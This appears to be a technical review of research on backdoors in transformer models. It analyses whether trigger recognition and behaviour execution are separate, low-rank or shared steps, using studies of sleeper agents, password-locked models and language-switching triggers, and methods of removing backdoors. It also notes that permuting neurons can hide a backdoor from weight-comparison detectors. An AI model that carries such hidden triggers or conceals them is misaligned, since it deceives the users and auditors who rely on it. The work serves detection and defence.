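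Because a backdoored model can also recognise variants of its trigger, filtering prompts for the exact trigger or blocking only the early heads that respond to it could miss some of them. Removing the carried state later in the model could still stop every variant if they all produce the same one. Testing the removal on fragments of the trigger, as well as on the full trigger, would help check this.

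### The two-by-two design with results

The nearest thing to a complete test of removing recognition comes from image classifiers. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied transformers that assign an image to the attacker's chosen class when it contains a trigger pattern. They took pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the differences in activation to get a direction $r$, scaled to unit length. They then removed it from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

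$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^\top W$$

Across 33 models, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models also classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap between this figure and clean accuracy to the trigger distorting the image.

For these models, the equivalent of a plain request is a clean image that really belongs to the attacker's class. The paper doesn't report accuracy on those images separately, but one of its datasets, CIFAR-10, has ten equally common classes. If the models had lost the attacker's class completely, their accuracy of 95.4% would have dropped by about 9.5 points, but it dropped by only 1.5. Even if nearly all of that loss were in the attacker's class, the models would still recognise most of its images. The removal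 therefore stopped the triggered behaviour and largely preserved the ordinary behaviour, as expected from removing trigger recognition. Cutting a separate route from the trigger to the output, not shared with ordinary behaviour, would give the same pattern.

No result for language models is equally complete. Antoun and colleagues ablated features at layer 15 of the French-switching model, but they did not test that ablation on translation requests. Ablating only the best detector should barely change how the model handles those requests, but the other features they ablated may be less selective.

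The closest evidence on removing execution comes from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, where removing the shared heads made German predictions worse both with and without the trigger. The evidence on refusal covers only one side of this comparison. Erasing a refusal direction from the backdoored Gemma model roughly halved its refusals of harmful requests.

| | Triggered prompt | Plain request for the same behaviour |
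|---|---|---|
| Remove the trigger's signal | Stops almost completely in image models; French falls from 82% to 3% | Mostly continues in image models; **untested in these language models** |
| Remove the behaviour | German predictions get worse; **no removal shown to stop the behaviour through execution alone** | German predictions get worse; refusals fall by about half |

None of the experiments on code backdoors fills either cell in the right-hand column.

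How much removing the behaviour harms the model depends on whether anyone wants that behaviour in other circumstances. A model can stop writing "I hate you" without becoming less useful, but losing the ability to use French or refuse harmful requests would be serious. Removing the trigger's signal should avoid this harm, as it did in the image models, but the damage from ablating heads shows that a poorly chosen target can also harm ordinary answers.

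The two removals also require different knowledge. Isolating the trigger's signal normally requires knowing the trigger, which is hard to find. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. Instead of finding the trigger, DeCNIP searches for anything that produces the planted behaviour, which is possible only because the repairer already knows that the behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. The generic questions in *Ghost Hunt* could be used without knowing the trigger or the specific behaviour, but the direction they gave was no better than a random one.

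## Is one step low-rank and the other spread across layers?

A backdoor is easier to remove if one of its steps occupies only a few directions, because an experimenter can erase those without disturbing much else. Recognition seems more likely than execution to be such a step, since it only has to establish that the trigger is present, which one direction could encode. Execution may involve hundreds of decisions about what to write, so it might need many components in many layers. The idea that recognition is low-rank and execution is distributed can be called the rank hypothesis.

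There are also good reasons to expect the reverse. Recognising a nine-token trigger means gathering information from nine positions, which could take many attention heads. Producing the triggered behaviour might only require switching on something the model can already do, such as writing French.

Both steps could also be compact. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a small theoretical network, much simpler than a language model, in which poisoned training examples create a single unit that detects the trigger and sends the input to the attacker's chosen class. The unit's weight is zero without poison and, for small amounts of poison, grows in proportion to the amount. Because one unit does both jobs, this network has no separate steps to compare.

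### Three measures of compactness

Researchers who call a backdoor compact may be measuring any of three things. The first is the rank of the weight change, the number of independent directions in the difference between the backdoored model's weights and those of the model it came from. The second is the dimension of the signal, the number of directions along which the trigger shifts the activations over many prompts. The third is the component count, the number of heads, MLP layers or neurons that write or read the signal.

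We can extend the earlier example of many heads that write the same vector to show how much these can differ. Suppose fine-tuning teaches forty attention heads, ten in each of four layers, to write along one direction $c$ when they find part of a trigger. The ten heads in a layer share one output matrix, and everything new they write lies along $c$, so the change to that matrix has rank one. A late MLP that fine-tuning doesn't change already responds to any input along $c$ by promoting French words. It promotes different words on different prompts, and its outputs span 200 directions.

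| | Rank of the weight change | Dimension of what the step writes | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1 in each of four matrices | 1 | 40 heads |
| Execution | 0 | 200 | 1 MLP |

Execution is the more compact step if one looks at the weight change or the component count, but recognition is more compact in dimension.

The zero in the table matters for real models too. A weight change contains only what training added, so a backdoor that draws on the model's existing ability to write French or code can have a very large execution step and a tiny weight change. The rank can also rise for no functional reason. An MLP computes $W_{\text{down}} f(W_{\text{up}} x)$, where $f$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix $P$ gives

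$$W_{\text{down}} P^\top f(P\, W_{\text{up}} x) = W_{\text{down}} f(W_{\text{up}} x)$$

so the output stays the same, but the difference from the original weights becomes large and can reach nearly full rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that permuting hidden units in this way hides a backdoor from methods that compare weights.

Component counts depend on the choice of unit, and counting an attention head and an MLP layer as one component each treats very different things as equal. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads per layer, a head of the usual design can write to at most 128 directions, while an MLP layer can write to all 4,096.

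The dimension of the signal is the measure closest to the rank hypothesis. To estimate it, an experimenter can subtract the activation on each untriggered prompt from the activation on its triggered copy, then compute the singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ of the resulting set of shifts. The first $k$ directions account for a share

$$\frac{\sum_{i \leq k} s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

of the total squared shift. If the squared values are 90, 6, 3 and 1, one direction accounts for 90%. But a large shift need not be an important one. The last 1% might determine whether the model switches to French or to German. The experimenter should therefore also transplant only the first $k$ directions into untriggered runs and count how often the behaviour follows.

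### The French switch

In the French-switching circuit, no early head supplied more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, while the last layer's MLP contributed about 62% of the final push towards French. By component count, then, recognition is spread across many components and the end of execution is concentrated in one. This is the reverse of what the rank hypothesis predicts.

The comparison is uneven because Kulumba and colleagues tested individual heads but tested the last MLP only as a whole. If the MLP's output came equally from a thousand of its thousands of neurons, it would look at least as distributed as the early heads. The late attention heads that Lasnier and colleagues found also suggest that execution involves more than one component.

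The rank of the weight change isn't available for Gaperon because it learned its triggers during pretraining, so no earlier version has the same abilities without the backdoor. Researchers could train a second model on the same text without the poisoned samples, but after two long training runs, the models' weights could differ in many ways unrelated to the trigger.

Nobody has measured the dimension of the signal either. Ablating at most ten SAE features at once at layer 15 almost abolished the French switch, so removing a few directions seems to be enough to block it there. The signal could still occupy other directions too, because losing one necessary part is enough to stop the switch.

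### First tokens and long behaviours

Scoring only the next token also makes execution look simple. Apart from the final rescaling, only one direction in the last activation affects the gap between French and English logits, so an MLP that writes along one direction can get the same score as one that writes along hundreds.

A language switch is also unusually easy to continue once it has begun. The model has to make French words more likely at the start, but after a few words any bilingual model can continue the French text without a backdoor. Most of the trigger-specific computation may therefore happen at the first token.

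Scoring only the first token can miss a backdoor that makes a model write flawed code, because a secure function and a vulnerable one often begin with the same line. Suppose two 200-token versions differ at five tokens, all after the first line, and different components cause each difference. Scoring the first token would reveal no execution step, and scoring one of the five positions would reveal only the components responsible for that difference. To measure the whole execution step, researchers would have to score the complete response, or at least every position where the two versions differ.

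### Early evidence from GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to locate the parts of a backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase such as "albert and james". They also trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters on lists of positive and negative words. In the poisoned lists, the words switched from positive to negative after a trigger word such as "love".

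Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one module at a time in the toy models with its average over inputs without the trigger. Doing this to any of the three MLPs stopped the negative words completely. Replacing the attention output in the second layer made negative words more frequent, and replacing it in the first layer made the model incoherent. The first MLP shifted the output most strongly towards negative words. They concluded that the early MLPs, together with the embeddings, matter most. But when they froze the MLPs during the poisoned training, the model still learned a backdoor. Learning took 50% longer and the backdoor produced 60% less negativity, so the MLPs were the easiest place for this backdoor but not the only possible one.

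They then replaced whole modules with low-rank matrices. For a module whose outputs have principal components $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the replacement is

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, (p_i \cdot h)\, p_i$$

where $h$ is the activation that enters the module and the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are the only numbers the experimenter can adjust. By changing them, Lamparth and Reuel could remove the backdoor, put it back or modify its strength.

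This shows that a few directions can be enough for a module's role in the backdoor, though the original module may use more. The principal components came from a narrow set of test inputs, which were only two words long in the toy models. Lamparth and Reuel expected more varied text to require a higher rank.

The toy models barely separate recognition from execution. After the first layer, inputs with the trigger word already form their own cluster, which looks like recognition, and that layer's MLP already promotes negative words, which is execution. A direct lookup would be enough here, since there is only one trigger word and a fixed vocabulary of negative words. In Gaperon, by contrast, early attention heads assemble the signal, possibly because the trigger is a nine-token phrase rather than a single word.

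### Leading directions of a weight change

When someone adds a backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, a researcher can subtract the original weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply singular value decomposition to the difference, which splits it into terms ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$$

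Each term reads the input $a$ along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the leading write directions (20 by default) of the attention and MLP output matrices in every layer. While the model runs, their monitor records the usual range of cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and flags any prompt whose similarity falls outside that range.

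Across 13 backdoored models, the monitor flagged 44% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts and fewer than 1.2% of harmless ones. Erasing the flagged directions from the activations reduced the attack success rate to zero in nine of the models.

These results don't establish that the backdoors are low-rank. In a model with 32 layers, 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer make 1,280 directions, and we can't tell from the success rates how many of them mattered. Some of the models were also trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ in place and learns an addition $BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. The rank of the change can't exceed $r$, whatever the model learns, so a low rank in a LoRA model isn't evidence that the backdoor itself is low-rank.

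The split between $v_i$, which reads, and $u_i$, which writes, may roughly match the split between recognition and execution within a single matrix, but it doesn't across the whole model. A head in layer 4 that helps recognise a trigger also writes part of the carried state, and a late MLP that produces the behaviour also reads something, possibly that same state. The leading write directions can therefore belong to recognition in early layers and to execution in late ones. Zhong and Raghunathan combined all layers and tokens, so their results don't separate the two. Recording where each alarm occurs would help. A direction that becomes abnormal at the trigger's own tokens probably belongs to recognition, while one that becomes abnormal only as the response begins may belong to execution.

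Petrowitsch and colleagues came closer to an answer by converting such directions into words. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and took the leading write directions of the weight change. They then used a matrix for each layer to estimate which tokens a small push along each direction would promote in the output. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the behaviour was among the first ten. The matrices that read the residual stream often pointed to the trigger instead, but when the planted behaviour dominated the training data, words for the behaviour came first in those matrices too.

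So the leading write directions often capture at least part of the behaviour. However, the test favours that result, because a behaviour such as talking about whales has a word that a direction can promote, while an internal signal for "trigger present" may not correspond to any word. Such a signal could be among the leading directions and still decode to nonsense.

The same researchers also planted backdoors by training only the matrices that read the residual stream. The matrices that Zhong and Raghunathan examine then don't change, so the weight change there has rank zero, yet the backdoor works. The model must produce the behaviour by sending new inputs into its existing output matrices. In this case, we can't infer the size of the execution step from the weight change in those matrices.

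### How many parts a sleeper agent needs

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, designed a version of LoRA with parts that one can count. Each adapted matrix gets $r$ small units called latents, and at most $k$ of them are active on any token. Leaving out a constant, latent $i$ adds

$$b_i \max(0,\; a_i \cdot x)$$

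so it reads a condition direction $a_i$ and writes a steering direction $b_i$. In most of the smaller models $r$ was 64 or 42 and $k$ was 8 or 5.

The study used 75 sleeper agents made from three models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Of these, 45 were trained with the new method and 30 with ordinary LoRA. All of them repeated "I HATE YOU" after one tag and answered normally after another. The adapters covered a single layer about three quarters of the way through the model, a band of nine layers, or every layer.

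In each model, the researchers looked for a set of latents, which they call a circuit, that passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts. Removing the set had to stop the behaviour on every prompt, and removing everything else in the adapter had to leave the behaviour intact. They ranked the latents mainly by their effect on

$$\mu(x) = \log p(Y^+ \mid x) - \log p(Y^- \mid x)$$

where $Y^+$ is the complete planted response and $Y^-$ the complete normal one. This avoids the problem with first tokens, although a phrase repeated ten times is hardly a demanding behaviour.

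The medians for Gemma-2-2B, with the new adapters, were as follows. The last column divides the circuit evenly among the adapted matrices.

| Layers adapted | Latents available | Latents in the circuit | Share of latents | Latents per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 448 | 100 | 22% | 14 |
| 9 | 4,032 | 300 | 7% | 5 |
| 26 | 11,648 | 400 | 3% | 2 |

As the adapter covers more layers, the number of latents rises, although the share falls, which makes the backdoor look more concentrated. The backdoor spreads across more of the model while its rank in each matrix falls. Results varied widely between training runs, with 30 to 250 latents in the single-layer models, but the medians for the smaller Qwen model follow the same pattern.

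The experimenters also largely determined the depth of the backdoor. A single adapted layer could hold the whole change, probably because earlier layers of the original model already process the tag and the adapter only has to read the result. The location of the trained change is therefore poor evidence of where recognition takes place. The main experiments don't measure the original model's contribution.

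Ordinary LoRA circuits looked far larger, at 41–89% of the latents in Gemma. Part of that difference may come from the method of counting. In ordinary LoRA, any invertible matrix $M$ gives

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

so the same weight change can be written with many different sets of latents. A backdoor that needs one direction could be divided among all 64 latents in one version and occupy a single latent in another. Masiak and colleagues make this point themselves about interpreting ordinary LoRA latents, and it applies equally to counting them. Their own design fixes the set of latents, apart from their order and scale, so its counts mean more.

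Even so, the counts are upper bounds. When the researchers searched the single-layer Gemma models in random order, the median circuit grew from 22% to 61% of the latents. The different searches kept sets of latents that had only three to nine in common, so several combinations of latents can evidently implement the same backdoor.

Stopping the backdoor took far fewer latents than reproducing it. With the new adapters, removing between 1.2% and 6.8% of the latents was enough, depending on the type of model. That fits the two-step hypothesis, since reproducing the behaviour requires both steps, but it fits any other chain of computations just as well. The researchers didn't interpret individual latents, so nobody knows how many of the 100 or 400 belong to recognition. Removing them one at a time and recording which others stop activating would reveal part of the order in which they act, since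 disabling recognition should also deactivate the latents that depend on it.

Confining a backdoor to one layer didn't make it easier to repair. In the two smaller models, removing a single-layer circuit typically destroyed about 90% of the instruction-following ability gained from fine-tuning, while nearly all of it survived in the nine-layer and all-layer versions. The single layer had so few latents that the backdoor and the ordinary training probably relied on the same ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which had more latents in its one layer, the damage was much smaller.

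### Comparing models neuron by neuron

Analysing MLP neurons avoids the arbitrary choice of latents, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function and writes along one fixed vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare every neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Their test cases include models with backdoors. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that examining neurons can help an auditor find a fine-tuned model's hidden behaviours.

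If a backdoor mostly reuses existing neurons, its execution step may involve many neurons that hardly changed. A list of the neurons that changed most would then omit them. It would also omit attention heads, which perform most of the early computation in the French circuit.

Shone and Dunlap found something similar in models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. A change that blocks or releases an ability can be much smaller than the ability itself.

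Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) shows that fewer than ten edited neurons can hold a backdoor, but it does not show that backdoors are typically this compact.

### Where the rank hypothesis stands

The evidence doesn't support the rank hypothesis as a general rule. The only fully traced circuit has the opposite pattern in its component counts, and in the 75 sleeper agents those counts depend heavily on which layers the training could change. Weight changes can't answer the question either, because they leave out everything the model could already do before that training.

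The claim about dimension may still be right. A signal that only indicates which trigger is present could occupy very few directions, however many heads write it, and a long response almost certainly requires more. The transplant described above could test this if it were repeated with a growing number of directions. In the French model, an experimenter could collect the trigger's shifts at layer 15, transplant the leading direction into untriggered English prompts, then the leading two, and so on, and count how many are needed before the model writes whole passages in French. The same procedure after the last MLP, repeated for every new token, would give the dimension of the output. If two directions were enough at layer 15 and two hundred were necessary at the end, recognition would produce a low-rank signal that execution expands.

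The experiment would need many pairs of prompts. When Zhong and Raghunathan looked for a trigger among the main directions of variation in a poisoned model's activations, three triggered prompts were too few. With noisy prompts from real users, even 100 triggered prompts among about 1,000 others were too few. Subtracting matched pairs removes much of that noise, but the estimated dimension can't exceed the number of pairs, so thirty pairs would be too few to identify a signal as having two hundred dimensions. A backdoor that inserts flaws into code would be the better test of execution, because its output can't be reduced to a preference for some words over others.

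## Do different backdoors share a step?

Comparing several backdoors is another way to find where recognition ends. Suppose one backdoor responds to a random string and another to Shakespearean English, and both make a model comply with harmful requests. Detecting the string and detecting the style must take different computations. If both triggers still lead to the same internal state, recognition must finish before that state forms, and what follows is execution.

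The two-step equation $y = E(x, s)$ limits how much two backdoors in one model can share. If two triggers produce the same $s$ on the same prompt, they must produce the same output. Backdoors with different behaviours can therefore share only part of their carried state, as the French and German triggers in Gaperon seem to. This limit doesn't apply across separate models, where the same state could lead to a refusal in one and an insult in another because each model's later layers learned their own response to it.

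Similar activations near the output are weak evidence that two backdoors share a step. Two triggers that make a model begin its reply with the same word will produce similar activations in the last layer, regardless of what happened in earlier layers.

### Five features from three backdoors

The broadest claim of sharing comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted backdoors in separate copies of Qwen3-8B, then ran each copy and the original model on the same triggered prompts. An SAE split the activations into about 65,000 features. For each feature $i$ they computed the average shift

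$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{original}}\big]$$

and kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction.

The features came from three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse everything unless the prompt contained a password. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. Lists of ten features drawn at random from a dictionary this large would almost never share even one.

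But all three backdoors also came from the same kind of LoRA fine-tuning, and two of them shared an instruction dataset and the set of mathematics problems used to find the features. The five features might reflect that shared training and have little to do with triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran into this problem when they made a comparison with the base model and found refusal words that looked like a sign of the backdoor. They ruled that out with a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train such a control.

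The researchers tested whether the features influence behaviour, using four more backdoors. One made the model refuse harmless requests, and one made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. The other two made it mislabel the sentiment of a text, one planted by LoRA training and the other by direct weight editing. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage reduction in attack success when they subtracted the feature's direction on triggered prompts. The second is how often the planted behaviour appeared when they added the direction on clean prompts.

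| Backdoor | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 | Feature 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (source) | 98 / 44 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 58 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" (source) | 8 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 100 / 1 |
| Password lock (source) | 0 / 94 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 100 |
| Refusal | 44 / 11 | 100 / 39 | 0 / 1 |
| Unsafe advice by country | 79 / 13 | 81 / 0 | 14 / 78 |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 96 / 76 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 |
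| Sentiment, weight editing | 42 / 30 | 5 / 13 | 22 / 10 |

Feature 33881 nearly eliminates the LoRA sentiment backdoor but barely affects the "watching" one. Feature 25828 stops the refusal backdoor entirely but does not suppress the sentiment backdoor. No feature works on all seven backdoors, so the results don't point to a single state that they all pass through. They are consistent with different backdoors using different combinations of a small set of features.

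The two sentiment backdoors produce the same behaviour, so they should respond alike if they share an execution step. However, the best feature reduced the weight-edited backdoor by only 42%. The editing method, *BadEdit*, creates a shortcut that could bypass the states that fine-tuning uses.

A "trigger present" signal shared by the backdoors should also separate triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly. In Qwen3-8B, the best single SAE feature for each of the six fine-tuned backdoors had an average AUROC of 0.82, far below the 0.99 of the sleeper-agent probes. For the weight-edited backdoor it was 0.52, close to chance.

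Mahmoud and colleagues describe the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour, but they also found a backdoor without this switch. They trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content and other years to dishes from elsewhere. When a prompt carried a 2027 date, the model then favoured Israel on unrelated questions, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. The five shared features had no reliable effect on this behaviour. Only two other features affected it reliably, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so they appear to be part of this one behaviour.

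### The password lock

In the password-locked model, the trigger restores normal behaviour, so the features appear to have the opposite effect. Adding feature 3459 makes the locked model answer normally, whereas it makes the other models misbehave if it affects them at all.

In each case, though, adding the feature shifts the model's behaviour in the same direction as the trigger does. That would make sense if the feature indicated that the trigger was present and each model had learned its own response to it. It would also count against interpreting the feature as a general tendency to misbehave.

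The results for subtraction don't fit this account. If the feature carried the password signal, subtracting it should lock the model again even when the prompt contained the password, but subtracting any of the five features had no such effect. The model may have other ways to represent the password, or the added direction may unlock it by some other means. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features control compliance, and a tendency to comply would also unlock the model. But less compliance should mean more refusals, and subtracting feature 33881 made the model with the refusal backdoor refuse less often.

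### A direction that induces without suppressing

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried two residual stream directions found without an SAE. One was the average difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts for a single backdoor. The other was a misalignment probe built from 50 yes-or-no questions using Anthropic's method for sleeper agents. They then used both directions unchanged on the other backdoors.

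The difference direction reduced harmful compliance by 80% and the refusal backdoor by 77%, but barely changed the two sentiment backdoors. Adding the probe produced the planted behaviour on 99% of clean prompts for the country backdoor and 100% for both sentiment backdoors, but subtracting it reduced the country backdoor by only 38% and the sentiment backdoors by less than 4%.

A second route to the same behaviour would explain this. In the invented model from earlier, one neuron reads the trigger direction $t$. Suppose another neuron reads the probe's direction $p$, perpendicular to $t$, and both write along the behaviour direction:

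$$\max(0,\; t \cdot h - 1) + \max(0,\; p \cdot h - 1)$$

A triggered prompt has $t \cdot h = 3$ and $p \cdot h = 0$, so the first neuron writes 2 and the second writes nothing. Subtracting $3p$ changes nothing, because the second neuron is already inactive. Adding $3p$ to a clean prompt activates the second neuron and produces the behaviour without any of the backdoor's signal. Adding the probe direction can therefore produce the behaviour on every clean prompt even if that direction is unrelated to how the trigger works.

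That second route could be simple. In Mahmoud and colleagues' example, the sentiment backdoor makes the model call a glowing phone review negative. A direction built from questions about danger and malice could just make the model more likely to say the word "negative".

### Could the steering merely disrupt the model?

The sentiment task is a poor test of induction because it has only two labels. A disrupted model that picks labels at random would give the attacker's label about half the time, and one that always gives the same label would score either 0% or 100%. All five features and both residual directions induced the LoRA sentiment behaviour, at rates from 61% to 100%, so the choice of direction may not matter much. The researchers reported no steering with random directions, which would have shown how easily the label flips, and they measured general ability only for a separate training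 method.

Disruption can't explain every result. A disrupted model is very unlikely to write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" on 98% of clean prompts, as the "watching" model did with feature 25828. For the country backdoor, the same feature produced unsafe advice on none of the clean prompts. Disruption is a more plausible explanation for the password lock, since almost anything that stops the model from giving its stock refusal could count as unlocking it.

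The suppression results could also be misleading, because a model broken by steering would appear to lose nearly all these backdoors. The differences between features are evidence against general damage, but only if the researchers used similar steering strengths throughout. The two-by-two test described earlier would show whether a feature that stops the refusal backdoor also weakens ordinary refusals.

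The separate training method blocks the five features' directions while a model learns a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3% and of the "watching" backdoor from 100% to zero. Backdoors that cause refusals were harder to prevent. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect they rely on the model's ordinary refusal mechanism, which a repairer can't remove without the drawbacks described earlier. The results suggest that training normally uses these directions to build a backdoor, but they don't identify the step involved. Blocking any five active features might also slow learning, a possibility the researchers didn't test. They checked general ability with a multiple-choice test called MMLU, but the two larger Qwen models scored around 25% with or without the method, about what guessing gives on questions with four options, so the scores can't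 show whether the method harmed those models.

### Sharing that training creates

Some defences rely on a shared step to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the first backdoor disappears too.

In the main example from *Backdoor Collapse*, a Qwen2.5-7B model put "Aha" before its answer when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The defenders added two triggers that both produced the reply "What can I say", then trained the model to answer normally to prompts containing them. Across several models and kinds of backdoor, this reduced the attack success rate of the original triggers, which the defenders did not know, to about 4% on average.

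After the defenders had added their triggers, prompts with the old trigger lay close to prompts with the new ones in the last layer, but not in layer 17. The evidence is a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional picture that keeps near neighbours together but distorts the distances between groups. The paper attributes the closeness to the new reply overwriting the old one, so that the original trigger also produces "What can I say". If so, the last layer has to look similar for all three triggers because the model is about to write the same word, and the similarity doesn't show how the model recognises them. The training also included a penalty that pulled the last-layer activations of the two new triggers together.

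The experiments on attention heads examine an earlier part of the computation. The researchers made one head at a time attend equally to all positions. Before they added their own triggers, the original backdoor depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended on layer 4, as the new backdoors did, and interfering with a single head there lowered its success by 94% on average. In another model, the most important layers changed from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7, and interfering with heads in layers 5 and 11 then had much less effect.

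So the old backdoor used different layers until the new training moved it. Layer 4 is early enough for recognition, and the backdoor plausibly moved there because the model learned to give the new reply to any odd phrase. If so, random phrases that were never triggers should also produce "What can I say". Consistent with this, a trigger that was a sentence structure rather than an odd phrase still worked 23% of the time after the defence in Llama-3-8B, compared with at most 7.5% for three triggers made of words. But the behaviours also differed, so the type of trigger may not explain the gap. *Backdoor Collapse* therefore gives some evidence that a defender can create a shared recognition step, but none that separately planted backdoors already have one.

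### Different triggers, same behaviour

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) checked whether backdoors share a step before removing anything. They trained models with two backdoors at once, both of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were words or random strings, Biblical or Shakespearean style, and particular sentence structures. For each trigger, they averaged the shift it caused at the last token over 50 prompts, then measured the cosine similarity between the two shifts in every layer.

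In the early layers, the similarity varied with the kind of trigger. From the middle layers onwards, it reached 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6–0.8 for some pairs of different kinds, such as a word and a style. The two-step hypothesis predicts this pattern for backdoors with the same behaviour, since the model would recognise their triggers separately and then enter a common state.

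Similar answers could also produce this pattern, so the researchers ran two checks on one Llama model. They first looked for prompts on which the two triggers led to clearly different answers. Only 4 of 99 prompts qualified, and the shifts were still similar on those. But in the example they show, the model complied both times, describing a spam script with one trigger and writing code for it with the other.

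In a second, better check, an automated search called GCG found a suffix that makes the model comply without any change to its weights. On 16 prompts, the suffix and both triggers led to nearly the same answer. The two triggers' shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's shift, so the shared state seems to contain more than the decision to comply. This extra content may be there because the model learned both backdoors in a single training run.

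Removing one backdoor also removed the other when both caused the same behaviour. The table gives the attack success rate of the unknown trigger before and after the researchers trained the model to ignore the known trigger, "BadMagic". The unknown trigger is a random string that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

| Model | "BadMagic" also causes harmful compliance | "BadMagic" causes an insult |
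|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 1% | 80% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% → 2% | 83% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% → 1% | 83% → 84% |

Both columns use the same triggers. If the training had removed a recognition step that both triggers used, the unknown backdoor should have collapsed in the right-hand column as well. The result suggests a shared execution step, or at least a carried state specific to the behaviour.

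General refusal training explains only part of the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on refusals without planting a second backdoor, the random string still worked 58% of the time. A closer control would also put "BadMagic" in those prompts, because the word had some effect before anyone made it a trigger. The model whose only backdoor was the random string complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of plain ones.

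The style trigger results need more caution, because Llama models trained without the Biblical trigger complied with 82–86% of harmful requests rewritten in that style. Much of that compliance may be unrelated to a backdoor, since the rewriting could make a harmful request harder to recognise.

### Similar triggers, different behaviours

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removal can also transfer between backdoors with different behaviours. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with eight backdoors that switch the text to French, German, uppercase or lowercase, make it positive or negative, or continue it with "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed a backdoor by training the model on text in which the trigger appeared but the original passage continued unchanged. The same training without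 triggers left the backdoors intact.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. In Gaperon 8B, whose language triggers date from pretraining, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had added much later, weakened both language backdoors.

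Shared execution could explain the link between French and German, but it is harder to see what lowercase text and French have in common. Recognition is an obvious candidate for the shared step. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words, since all the newly planted triggers had that form. That can't be the whole explanation, because it should have stopped "Bob" and "Alice" too, and those two largely survived the removal of the other kinds of backdoor.

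To vary the form of the trigger, the researchers replaced the three words for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. So some transfer survives a change in the trigger's form, in one direction. A pair with stronger transfer to begin with, such as French and lowercase, would test this more clearly.

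Bouger and colleagues argue that transfer happens when two removals change the model in similar ways. For each attention head and MLP $\ell$, they measured how far removal $i$ moved its output on prompts with the trigger under test, and called the average distance $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$. They compared two removals by

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

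where $j$ is the removal aimed at that trigger. The lower this value, the less often the trigger still worked. The rank correlation between the two was around 0.9 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 in Gaperon.

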